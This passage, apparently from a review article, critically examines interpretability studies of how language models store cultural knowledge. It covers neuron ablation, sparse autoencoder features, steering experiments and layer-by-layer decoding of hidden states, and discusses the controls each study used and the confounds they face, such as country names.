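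Arabic would suit the first half of this design well, because *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) finds that preferred norms differ between Arab countries on topics that at least 15 of them share. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar with pictures from seven Spanish-speaking countries and questions in English. Removing a country's neurons lowered accuracy on that country's questions by 6.8 points for Mexico and 5.1 for Chile, but these drops amount to only about 11 and 6 questions. Removing another country's neurons often changed nearly as many answers. In the same test with six language groups in India, removing the neurons for Marathi speakers raised accuracy on that group's questions by 4 points. The pictures also contain clues of their own, such as landscapes and famous buildings.

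Text has a similar problem, because Mexicans and Spaniards use different words for cars, computers and potatoes. A probe could separate the two countries by vocabulary alone, so the scenes need neutral wording and a surface baseline. Translating them into English removes most of these differences in vocabulary but may also lose details of the custom. Researchers could avoid translation by using texts that people wrote themselves in two languages, for example in West Java, where many speak both Sundanese and Indonesian. But people there may use the two languages for different subjects and with different listeners, in which case topic and register would again vary with the language.

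## Neurons whose removal lowers cultural scores

Yamamoto and colleagues avoid much of the trouble with language by asking nearly all their questions in English. They looked for neurons that help six open models answer questions about culture, set those neurons to zero, and measured which abilities the models lost. Removing fewer than 1% of the neurons eliminated most of the models' advantage over guessing on everyday facts. It also clearly lowered scores on etiquette in five of the six models and on values in three.

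### Estimating each neuron's effect

The sure way to learn what a neuron contributes is to set it to zero and ask the questions again. Gemma 3 12B has over a million neurons of the kinds Yamamoto and colleagues considered, so testing them one by one would take far too long. Their method, CULNIG (Culture Neuron Identification Pipeline with Gradient-based Scoring), estimates the effect instead:

$$s = n \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial n} \;\approx\; P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x,\, n = 0)$$

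Here $n$ is the neuron's value and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the right answer $y$ to question $x$. The derivative is the rate at which this probability changes with $n$. Multiplying it by $n$ assumes that the rate stays the same as $n$ goes to zero. A single run of the model on a question gives the scores of all its neurons.

For each question, CULNIG keeps a neuron's highest score across tokens, because only some tokens carry cultural content. Removing the neurons selected this way lowered Gemma 3 12B's BLEnD score by 26 points, compared with 5 points when Yamamoto and colleagues averaged neuron scores over tokens instead.

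Assuming a constant rate can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose a neuron has the value $n = 4$ and nothing else favours the right answer over its one alternative, so that $P = 1/(1 + e^{-n})$. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 and would give it 0.50 without the neuron, so the true effect is 0.48. But the curve is almost flat at 4, so the score is only 4 × 0.018 = 0.07. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied a closely related estimate in five model families. They traced most of its error to curvature in the later parts of the network, which researchers can't work out from the neuron alone. CULNIG also gives more weight to questions that the model answers confidently, where flat curves are most common.

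These errors affect which neurons are listed, but they don't undermine the main result, because Yamamoto and colleagues then zeroed the listed neurons and retested the models.

### Two controls, and why the country's name matters

A neuron can score highly on BLEnD for reasons unrelated to culture, such as helping the model read four options and reply with a letter. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore scored every neuron again on the same items with the question deleted, leaving only the options and instructions, and subtracted this score from the first. Without the subtraction, fewer neurons were selected, but removing them did more damage to Gemma 3 12B's general commonsense and reading.

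The other control deals with the country's name, which appears in every BLEnD question. Yamamoto and colleagues had ChatGPT write short passages that a model can understand without knowing anything about the countries in them. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from only one company and spends the summer there. The model has to say which country he went to. They scored the neurons on this task and removed the top 1% from the list.

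This control made an enormous difference in two models. These are the scores on passages held back for testing:

| Model | All neurons | Neurons removed, with the control | Neurons removed, without the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| The other four | 100% | 99.6–100% | 98–100% |

Without the control, Yamamoto and colleagues would have removed neurons that Llama and Phi-4 need to say where Matthew spent the summer. Both models would then have failed every question about Indonesia, whether they understood the country well or knew only a list of facts about it. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so scores near zero suggest that the models had stopped giving usable answers.

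Any experiment that names a country in its prompts faces this problem, and few include such a check. However, a model can solve the reading task by copying a name from the passage, so a good score on this control doesn't show that the model can still use the name to recall anything about the country. The remaining neurons might also help the model recall general facts about countries. Yamamoto and colleagues did not test whether the models could still give Indonesia's capital or currency. If the models couldn't, "country neurons" would be a better name than "culture neurons".

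### What Gemma 3 12B lost

Yamamoto and colleagues chose the neurons using BLEnD questions on food, work and sport, and tested the models on BLEnD's other three categories: education, family, and holidays and leisure. They took the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons, then applied the country-name control, which left 8,087 neurons in Gemma 3 12B. They call these neurons culture-general because the neurons contribute across countries. Removing the same number of random neurons did not lower any of the model's cultural scores by more than about a point.

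Random guessing scores higher on some cultural question sets than on others, so a one-point drop matters more on some sets. The last column corrects for this by dividing the points lost by the difference between the original score and the chance score.

| Question set | Chance | Before | After | Points lost | Share of score above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD (everyday facts) | 25.0 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 26.3 | 67% |
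| CulturalBench (facts) | 25.0 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 16.1 | 30% |
| NormAd (etiquette) | 33.3 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 6.5 | 26% |
| WorldValuesBench (values) | 49.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 5.6 | 39% |

The model lost a larger share of its above-chance score on the values task than on CulturalBench, which asks about facts. The values task gives partial credit for near misses, so random answers already earn 49.9. The model had only 14 points above that to lose, and it lost 39% of them. Measured in points, the model seems to have lost mainly facts, with smaller losses in etiquette and values.

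However, a model could probably score well above chance on the values task by ignoring the country and always giving the most common answer worldwide. Some of the drop in score may therefore come from the model getting worse at predicting how people in general answer surveys, rather than how Indonesians and Spaniards differ. Comparing the model's predictions for different countries before and after removal would show whether they had become more alike.

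### Six models

The same calculation for every model shows that scores on cultural facts fall consistently, while scores on cultural values do not. CommonsenseQA, a set of general commonsense questions, serves as a comparison. An asterisk marks a change that Yamamoto and colleagues could not distinguish from the effect of removing random neurons.

| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | Values | CommonsenseQA |
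|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 67% | 30% | 26% | 39% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59% | 21%* | 25% | 24%* | 3%* |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 38% | 33% | 29% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 74% | 70% | 87% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 39% | 30%* | gain of 10%* | 16% |
| Falcon3 10B | 68% | 32% | 30% | gain of 14%* | 13% |

Llama's losses are the largest but the least informative about culture, because it also lost 44% of its commonsense score above chance. It fell to chance at judging whether a sentence answers a question. Phi-4 and Falcon3 lost about 70% of their BLEnD score above chance but did no worse on values. In those two models, at least, predicting survey answers does not require most of what the neurons contribute to answering questions about everyday facts.

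In most models, removing the neurons also lowers scores far more on BLEnD, the set used to find them, than on the other sets. The test questions cover new topics but have the same format. Yamamoto and colleagues also asked BLEnD's short-answer questions in each country's own language. With the neurons removed, five models lost between 16% and 25% of their correct answers, and Llama lost 53%. The neurons therefore matter across languages and without a list of options, but they seem to matter most for the kind of question used to find them.

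### Do facts and values share neurons?

Removing neurons chosen with questions about food, work and sport also affects scores on etiquette and, in half of the models, clearly affects scores on values. Yamamoto and colleagues chose a second set of neurons in Gemma 3 12B, using half of NormAd's etiquette stories instead of BLEnD. The two sets shared 1,347 neurons, about 17% of each. Two random sets of this size would share about 60.

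They then removed the neurons that were in only one of the sets, and those that were in both. As shares of the score above chance, the losses were:

| Neurons removed | Number | BLEnD | NormAd | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen on facts only | 6,740 | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| Chosen on etiquette only | 6,642 | 5% | 22% | 8% |
| Chosen on both | 1,347 | 23% | 6% | 10% |

In the top row, removing the neurons chosen only on facts lowers the etiquette score by about as much as removing those chosen only on etiquette. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the same neurons can encode knowledge and values. But the middle row shows that Gemma 3 12B can lose over a fifth of its etiquette score above chance and keep nearly all its everyday facts, so facts and etiquette are partly separable in this model. Yamamoto and colleagues attribute the small effect on facts to NormAd being smaller and narrower,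 which may have let irrelevant neurons onto the list. That would explain a weak effect on everything, but not an effect on etiquette of this size.

Etiquette also differs from values, because a model judging whether a dinner guest in Egypt should clear his plate mainly needs to know the Egyptian rule, which is another fact. The evidence linking facts to values therefore comes from the values column, where removing these smaller sets of neurons lowers scores modestly.

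Some behaviour that should depend on cultural knowledge appears not to. In *AdaCultureSafe*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 4,800 descriptions of customs from 22 countries. For each custom, they asked about five factual questions and made about five requests to criticise it, such as arguing that Chinese concern for "face" should give way to Western directness. Factual accuracy and respect in the responses were practically uncorrelated (−0.05 to 0.03). However, the models answered 81% to 94% of the factual questions correctly, so their knowledge varied little and any correlation with respect would be hard to detect. A model also needs little knowledge of a custom to refuse an insulting request about it.

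Kang and colleagues found that in the middle layers, factual questions shared fewer active neurons with one another than insulting requests did. They infer that facts have specialised neurons while respect comes from general safety training. This is plausible, but the insulting requests also resemble one another more, which could explain their greater overlap. They only compared prompts of the same type, so their result doesn't show how many neurons factual questions and insulting requests share.

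### Neurons for single countries

Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for culture-specific neurons, which contribute much more to questions about one country than to questions about the others. They scored each neuron separately for BLEnD's 16 countries and regions, and kept it for a country only if its score there was at least half a standard deviation above its average. In Gemma 3 12B, this gave between 2,101 and 3,041 neurons for each of the eight countries they studied.

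Removing a country's neurons generally lowered scores most on that country's BLEnD and CulturalBench questions. Averaged over the six models, removing Mexico's neurons lowered Mexico's score most and Spain's second most, and removing Indonesia's lowered Indonesia's score most and West Java's second most. Yamamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that related cultures share neurons, as one would hope of a model that had learned how cultures relate to one another.

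The pattern is inconsistent, however. Removing China's neurons lowered scores most for China and then Spain, while South Korea was among the least affected. If relatedness made no difference, the other Asian countries and regions would be expected to have an average rank of 9. Their actual average was 8.8 for China's neurons and 9.0 for Indonesia's, although "Asia" is a crude group that runs from Azerbaijan to the Koreas.

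On NormAd, removing a country's neurons did not reliably lower that country's score the most, and Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that these neurons capture less about etiquette and values. Chance could hide a small effect with about 35 stories per country, but the expected drop did appear on CulturalBench, which has even fewer questions per country. On this evidence, the neurons tied to one country hold mostly facts about it.

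### One understanding or shared storage

If a model had a general signal for "this depends on the culture", the neuron carrying it should help on most cultural questions. Yamamoto and colleagues checked this in Gemma 3 12B, using questions from all the categories and countries that the model answered correctly with a probability above 0.5. The highest-scoring culture-general neuron had a positive score on only 29% of them. The top neuron for Iran had a positive score on only 38% of the questions about Iran. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the neurons store many separate cultural concepts rather than acting as a general signal.

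This is reasonable for the few neurons plotted. But a general signal could still be spread over many neurons, each contributing to some of the questions, and looking at neurons one at a time would miss it. A single neuron can also help represent several unrelated meanings.

For the same reason, finding that food and etiquette share neurons doesn't show that a model has connected them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, selected 3,000 neurons in two Llama 2 models for each of 12 kinds of fact, such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother. Removing the neurons selected for a star's constellation also made both models worse at naming a landmark's continent. Liu and colleagues suggest that both kinds of fact involve location, but that wouldn't mean the models understand landmarks through constellations. In other cases, removing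 the neurons for one kind of fact improved the answers on another.

The scores would also fall together if the model used the same neurons to look up any custom by country. Questions about Indonesian snacks and Indonesian presents both require the model to go from a country to something people do there. Removing the neurons used for that step would lower all four cultural scores even if the model stored every custom separately.

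In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to calling what neurons store "knowledge". They traced BERT's choice between "this" and "these" to just two neurons, using a gradient method like the one researchers use to locate facts. They also found that edits to a model's facts often failed to carry over to equivalent statements. For example, a model edited to make Rome the capital of Canada should also accept that Canada is the country whose capital is Rome. They conclude that MLPs store patterns of which words go together. Their experiments used older models and far fewer neurons, but a similar test would suit culture neurons. If researchers changed what a model holds about opening presents in Indonesia, its advice on souvenirs and its explanation of the custom should change too.

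Some evidence suggests that certain neurons represent values more abstractly. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the values a model expresses by default with those it expresses when prompted to. Amplifying neurons common to both cases made the model express the values more strongly, and automated descriptions linked many of these neurons to abstract ideas rather than particular words. However, the paper studies values in general and does not connect them to differences between countries.

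Yamamoto and colleagues' existing scores could help decide between these explanations. If the neurons represent how cultures differ, a neuron that matters for food questions about certain countries should also matter for etiquette stories about the same countries, and those countries should be close together in the World Values Survey. If the neurons are only shared storage, the countries a neuron matters for should not match from one topic to the next.

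### A failed attempt to find earlier culture neurons

Yamamoto and colleagues also repeated the study by Namazifard and Galke Poech, who had identified culture neurons by how selectively they fire and then subtracted language neurons. In Gemma 3 12B, this left only 60 neurons for Danish culture and 80 for German, but 2,462 for Chinese. Removing these "pure" culture neurons made little difference to how well the model predicted text from any of the six cultures, whereas in the original study it had caused most of the damage.

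Removing these neurons didn't noticeably change the scores on BLEnD, CulturalBench or NormAd either. This is hardly surprising for Danish and German, which had so few of them. But the Chinese set was about as large as the set CULNIG found for China, and removing CULNIG's set did lower the scores on questions about China.

Yamamoto and colleagues offer several possible reasons. They tested the model after it was trained to follow instructions, while the original study tested it before that training, and settings such as text length may have differed. They also suspect that most of the neurons from the original study respond to language, specifically to word patterns typical of texts from one culture. This would explain why removing them had so little effect on English questions. It also fits the weak results that Zhao and colleagues got from the entropy score on English questions about pictures.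 One failed replication with a different version of the model doesn't refute the original finding, but the evidence for those neurons now looks weak.

### What removal shows on the four tests

The study gives only indirect evidence of separation, because Yamamoto and colleagues did not try to distinguish cultures using hidden states, and the questions they used to find the neurons all name the country. But the country-name control rules out the simplest explanation, that the neurons merely pass the name along, and the culture-specific neurons show that models process different countries partly with different neurons.

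This is stronger evidence of generality than the mythology study or the language studies provide. The same neurons matter for new topics, other question formats and other languages, and in three models they clearly matter for values. It is still unclear whether they matter because they represent how cultures differ or because the model uses them to look up many separate facts.

Removal shows that the models need these neurons to answer well, but zeroing them only makes answers worse, and the test for use requires a change that fits a culture. Removal also doesn't show when a model draws on what it has learned, an objection that Floro and Benedetto (2026) raise against neuron studies in general in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*. They asked models whether a festival should pick a Chinese speaker on Feng Shui, an equally experienced white American speaker, or either one. The Chinese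 speaker is the preferred choice in their answer key, which many people would dispute. Gemma 2 9B picked the associated group in 89% of direct questions about which group an item belongs to, but in only 26% of such decisions. A model can evidently have the association without using it in a decision, and a drop in benchmark scores after removal would look the same whether or not the model used it.

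Yamamoto and colleagues did not test checking, although the neurons they found would suit a before-and-after comparison with true and false customs.

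## Sparse features that respond to one culture

The neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues removed may do much that is unrelated to culture, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these responses into distinct features. Two studies from 2026 used them to look for features specific to one culture, and both found features that are active mainly for one country. It is much less clear whether these features represent anything about the country beyond its name.

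### How a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state

Neurons probably mix meanings because a model has more meanings to represent than neurons. Two neurons can represent three meanings if each meaning has its own direction, such as (1, 0) for gifts, (−0.5, 0.87) for weddings and (−0.5, −0.87) for rivers. This works as long as few texts are about more than one of these meanings. But the first neuron's value changes with all three, and it is the same for weddings as for rivers.

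Researchers call this superposition. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $f_j$ is the direction for meaning $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that meaning is present. There are far more directions than numbers in $x$, but for any one text nearly all the $a_j$ are zero.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions from millions of hidden states. Its encoder turns a state into a long list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the state from them:

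$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature has its own column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is the feature's direction in the hidden state. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The squared difference penalises a poor copy of the state. The sum of the activations, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises using many features at once. One published autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B splits states of 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features. Training uses no labels for culture or anything else, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

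### Two scores that favour a country's name

Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched published autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 1,500 questions for each of 14 cultures from BLEnD, NormAd, the World Values Survey and a Pew survey of attitudes, and gave each feature $s$ two scores for each culture $C$:

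$$\nu_s^C = \mu_s^C - \gamma_s^C, \qquad \Delta_s^C = \mu_s^C - \mu_s^{\text{w/o}\,C}$$

Here $\mu_s^C$ is the feature's average activation on prompts about the culture, and $\gamma_s^C$ is its average for the other cultures. The difference, $\nu$, is the culture-specificity score. The other score, $\Delta$, measures the effect of adding the country to the prompt by comparing the same questions with and without it. Zou and colleagues looked for features that score highly on both.

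A feature that only detects the word "China" would score very well. If its activation is 8 whenever the word appears and 0 otherwise, both scores are 8. A feature for a Chinese custom that comes up in 15 of the 1,500 questions would have a culture-specificity score of only 0.08, even if its activation on those questions was also 8. A feature that recognised Chinese customs without the name would also be active on the prompts that leave out the country, which would lower its $\Delta$. In most cultures, one feature was far more active than all the others, which is what we would expect if it detected the name.

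### Paraphrases and the crossover near layer 19

Zou and colleagues argue that the features capture meaning because they persist when a question is reworded. They used ChatGPT to rewrite each question in five ways, and the top features for different versions of a question overlapped more than those for unrelated statements about different cultures.

Zou and colleagues also compared ordinary questions with fill-in-the-blank versions. In early layers, the top five features for one culture overlapped less between the two formats than in a baseline that compared different cultures. Around layer 19 this reversed, and in the final layers the overlap was about 25% for the same culture and less than 10% for the baseline. Two lists of five overlap by 25% when they share two of their eight distinct features. Zou and colleagues don't say which model this result comes from, but they mention 32,768 features,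 which fits Llama's autoencoder and not the smaller one they used for Gemma.

The sample prompts all keep the country's name. For example, a question about the most famous traditional sport "in \<country\>" still names the country when it is paraphrased or turned into a fill-in-the-blank or multiple-choice question. A feature that detects only the name would therefore pass both comparisons. The name could also explain the crossover. If Zou and colleagues read the features at the last token, the crossover may mark the layers by which attention has carried the name to the end of the prompt.

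### Removing ten features

To test whether the models depend on these features, Zou and colleagues removed the top one, five or ten at each layer in turn and asked multiple-choice questions. Gemma's accuracy fell most at layer 23, where removing ten features cut it from about 0.57 to 0.31. If every question had four options, as their sample question does, guessing would score 0.25, so Gemma lost about 80% of its advantage over guessing. Yamamoto and colleagues removed thousands of neurons to cause losses of that size.

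Removing ten random features made little difference, but this control is weak because nearly all features are inactive on any given prompt. Removing ten at random therefore takes away almost nothing, whereas Zou and colleagues removed the most active ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing an edit with others of the same size and measuring its effect on unrelated abilities. Zou and colleagues report no scores on questions unrelated to culture, so we can't rule out that their edit damaged the model more generally.

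Even a selective loss could come from losing the country's name. Yamamoto and colleagues checked for this. Zou and colleagues did not, and they report that the features matter most at layer 4 of 32 in Llama, which is early for representing anything more abstract than a word.

### Steering compared with a simple prompt

Zou and colleagues then steered the models by adding the features of the right culture and subtracting distracting ones, and tested the models on eight cultures. Their published averages do not match their scores for these cultures, so the table gives averages recalculated from them.

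| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.3% | 53.4% |
| Ordinary steering, without an autoencoder | 61.6% | 56.4% |
| Cultural prompting | 64.6% | 59.3% |
| Steering with sparse features | 65.0% | 61.6% |
| Prompting and sparse features together | 65.0% | 62.1% |

Steering with sparse features beat simple prompting by 0.4 points in Llama and 2.4 in Gemma, although the leads based on the published averages are 3 and 4 points. The results also vary by culture. In Llama, steering did better than prompting for Northern Nigeria (62% against 56%) but worse for Spain (68% against 75%). Zou and colleagues had to tune the steering strength for each culture, which may explain much of such a small lead.

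Combining a cultural prompt with the features added little, so Zou and colleagues infer that the two largely carry the same signal. This is plausible, and the result would be the same if the features mainly indicated to the model which country the question is about.

### A control for the name

Prompts that separate the name from the culture would show which kind of feature Zou and colleagues found.

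| Prompt | Detector of the word "China" | Feature for Chinese culture |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery note that mentions China in passing | Active | Mostly inactive |
| A scene built on a Chinese custom, with no names or telltale words | Inactive | Active |

Researchers could then remove the features and ask the model questions about scenes of the second kind. If the model answered less accurately but could still name the country in a passage that mentions it, the features would encode more than the country's name.

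Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran a similar control on supposed reasoning features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. Between 45% and 90% of these became more active when the researchers inserted a few words that strongly activate them, such as "wait", into unrelated text. For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote unrelated text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning text that did not, and none of the features passed this test. The test was strict, and even a useful feature might fail it, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples.

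Ma and colleagues also explain why autoencoders might favour words. In a simplified setting with perpendicular directions, the penalty removes any component of the state smaller than $\lambda/2$ and shrinks the others by that amount. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a country's name contributes one component of size 3. The customs in the prompts contribute the same combined length, but spread over 100 directions, with components typically about 0.3 in size. The autoencoder shrinks the name's component to 2.5 and sets about nine in ten of the customs' components to zero. Culture studies seem especially prone to this problem because names recur from prompt to prompt while customs vary.

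### Cultural Embeddings

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, took more care over names. They used about 200 statements for each of 22 countries. Half came from CANDLE, a collection in which every statement names its country, and GPT-4.1 wrote the other half about less familiar customs without naming the country. For each statement they recorded the highest activation of every feature at any token. They then chose features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation $A_j$ reveals about the country $C$:

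$$I(A_j;C) = \sum_{a,c} P(a,c)\,\log\frac{P(a,c)}{P(a)\,P(c)}$$

A feature that is equally active for every country scores zero. The chosen features make up the Cultural Embedding (CuE) of a text, and a country's prototype is the average CuE of its statements.

When Khanuja and colleagues selected features in Gemma 2 2B using only CANDLE, 14.1% were in the earliest layer. Adding the name-free half of the statements reduced this to 0.17%. This is direct evidence that names in the data draw the selection towards word detectors, and it counts against the features that Zou and colleagues chose. The CuE features may also include some word detectors, because half of the statements still contain names.

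In Gemma 2 9B, early layers have features for words such as "Indian" and "American", while later layers have features for Indian cuisine, Japanese governance and sanctions on Russia. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature for olives and olive oil, which Khanuja and colleagues interpret as evidence that the model has learned real agricultural ties. But a feature for olives would be active on any statement about olives, so the grouping may reflect only what the statements mention.

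The division between layers is also imprecise. Features for Mexican and Italian cuisine appear by layers 9 and 10, while layer 38 still has one for places in China and one for references to "American". The feature descriptions come from an automated service, and some look wrong. For example, a feature chosen for Thailand is described as "African countries and geography".

Khanuja and colleagues also trained a linear probe on statements with the names removed. It scored 53.2% (F1 averaged over countries), compared with 4.5% for guessing. They report no baseline that uses only the surface text, and their rewriting left in words such as "gelato". The probe scored above 30% even in the first layers, which suggests that the words alone reveal a good deal about the country.

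### An Anglophone default, and rarer concepts

When creative prompts named no country, 33.1% of Gemma 2 9B's responses were closest to the prototype for the United States and 26.9% to the prototype for the United Kingdom. This matches the default Eriksson and colleagues found in ratings of everyday norms. Some of this pattern may just reflect the English language, since the tasks included explaining photosynthesis and recounting the sinking of the Titanic.

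To steer towards a country, Khanuja and colleagues subtracted the average of the other prototypes from that country's prototype and added the resulting direction to the hidden states. They compared this with a prompt containing "I am from" and the country's name. Two language models judged which response represented the culture more faithfully and which used rarer concepts. Steering without the name won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24%, and won 53% on rarity and lost 17%. Steering combined with the prompt beat the prompt alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

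These results bear on whether a model lacks cultural knowledge or has it but doesn't use it. A steering direction can push the model towards temples or lemongrass, but it can hardly supply the details of a custom. If a steered model correctly describes a rare Thai custom, it must have learned the custom in training. Steering towards Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and 22 on rarity. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that the model knows things about countries like Thailand that it does not use by default.

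The comparison favours steering, however. For each country, the researchers chose the lowest steering strength at which the steered responses scored higher than the prompted ones. The features also came partly from statements written to be unusual, while the prompt used for comparison included no instruction to be unusual or even to set the response in the country. Rare concepts may also be wrong. For a review of an imaginary gadget, steering towards India produced a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" and the line "The spiritual awakening starts at the kitchen platform". The judges gave this response 7 out of 10 for faithfulness and 6 for rarity.

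Questions with an answer key provide better evidence, and on these, steering with Zou and colleagues' features brought out little that a simple prompt did not. But multiple-choice questions include the correct answer among the options, so they can't show how much more a model could recall without seeing it. The best evidence would be open questions that a model gets wrong under many different prompts but right under steering, with the steering strength chosen on a separate set of questions.

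Egypt and Israel were exceptions, where steering alone did worse than the prompt. Adding the country's name reversed this, but Khanuja and colleagues do not explain why. For Egypt, the late-layer feature they list as distinctive concerns Islam and is also listed for Turkey. One possible reason is therefore that the steering direction represents a region, and the name is needed to specify the country.

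### How far to trust the features

Another autoencoder might not learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller autoencoders on GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the model's states, while the unstable ones were less active and more often responded to fragments of words. The most active culture features are therefore probably reproducible, but the thousands of weaker ones that make up a Cultural Embedding are less likely to be.

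Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of autoencoders at or near random values. These autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits to what a model recalls (0.73 against 0.72), so a successful edit is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own units. They also built artificial data from known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of all the features, and almost all of those were among the most common. Country names are common in text and most customs are rare, so an autoencoder could easily find the names and miss the customs.

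An inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is missing. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that an autoencoder may split one concept among several features, or let a specialised feature take over part of a broader one. A feature for Asian food might stay inactive on a text about dumplings because a feature for Chinese food has taken over that case.

Arif and colleagues tested published autoencoders on their own cultural scenes. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the error in reconstructing the models' internal states was larger than the differences between scenes at almost every layer. The autoencoders worked better on Qwen 3.5 27B, where a single feature predicted fairly well whether the model would reject a false custom. But switching that feature on raised the share of rejections only from 46.2% to 49.5%, and tripling its strength did not raise it further.

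### What the features show on the four tests

Separation is likely but unproven. The best evidence for it is the probe on name-free statements, and a text-only classifier on the same statements would show how much of the probe's score comes from words that reveal the culture. Zou and colleagues' features add little evidence, because the names could explain their responses.

The features generalize to new wordings and formats as long as the prompt still names the country. Zou and colleagues combined facts, etiquette and survey answers without reporting separate results for each, so it is unclear whether the same features are involved in all three. A pilot study in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) found features that push a model towards individualism or collectivism, but it presents only sample responses as evidence and does not connect the features to countries.

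Steering gives stronger evidence than removing neurons that models use their internal representations of culture, because it moves responses towards a chosen country even when the prompt doesn't name one. Khanuja and colleagues checked that the text remained fluent, but not whether steering changed answers on other subjects.

Neither study tested whether the model checks that a stated custom is true. Arif and colleagues conclude that the Qwen feature tracks whether the model is about to depart from the stated custom, whether or not the custom is true. The feature is active in 89% of the answers that reject a false custom. When the prompt states a true custom, it is active in 65% of the answers that depart from the custom and 17% of those that follow it.

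## Following a cultural question through the layers

Researchers can also have a second language model describe hidden states in words, instead of interpreting sparse features one by one. In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) first used an untrained form of this approach. In 2026 they rewrote the paper around a trained form called CulTrace, which they used to describe every layer of three small open models as the models prepared to answer questions about a culture. Across the layers, the descriptions usually mention the topic of the question first, then the culture, then the answer. The second model probably supplies some of this apparent reasoning, and an ordinary fact lookup would follow the same order.

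### A second model that describes hidden states

The second model is called the decoder, and the model under study is the target. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the training method. The decoder starts as a copy of the target. In a typical training example, the target processes a prompt that assigns it a persona. The decoder receives the resulting hidden states but not the prompt, and is trained to answer questions about them, such as what kind of person the target will play. The training set has 16,732 examples and 3,359 personas.

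Yu and colleagues used this data to train 102 sets of added weights, one for each layer of three models: a Llama model and a Ministral model with 8 billion parameters each, and a Gemma model with 4 billion.

The target receives a question that names a country, followed by an instruction to think about the answer, give it in a single term and explain it. CulTrace reads the hidden states only at the tokens of this instruction. The instruction is the same for every question, so any information about snacks or Korea in its hidden states must have come from the question through attention. If the decoder also received the states of the question's own tokens, it could answer the question itself. Yu and colleagues ran CulTrace on 4,020 BLEnD questions about ten countries and on 1,916 questions they made from CANDLE, the collection of cultural statements that Khanuja and colleagues also used.

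### From snacks to Japan to Korea

For a question about snacks in South Korea, the descriptions first mention a snack, then Japan, then Korea, and finally the answer. Taken literally, the descriptions mean that the model represented the country as Japan before representing it as Korea.

To find out whether this order is typical, Yu and colleagues had a language model label each description by topic, culture and answer. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 descriptions, and the language model matched at least 97% of the labels they agreed on in each category. In all three targets, the topic came first on average, then the right culture, then the answer.

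The labelling rules make this order more likely, however. A description counts as matching the topic if it is loosely related to the question, but it counts as matching the culture only if it clearly refers to the right one. It counts as matching the answer only if it identifies the answer uniquely, so "a traditional Ethiopian dish" doesn't count when the answer is injera. If the decoder's descriptions simply became more precise from layer to layer, they would meet these three criteria in the same order.

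The layer at which the right culture first appears varies a lot between countries. These are averages for the BLEnD questions:

| | Llama (32 layers) | Gemma (34 layers) | Ministral (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.2 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| China | 12.8 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| Algeria | 21.9 | 25.9 | 26.2 |

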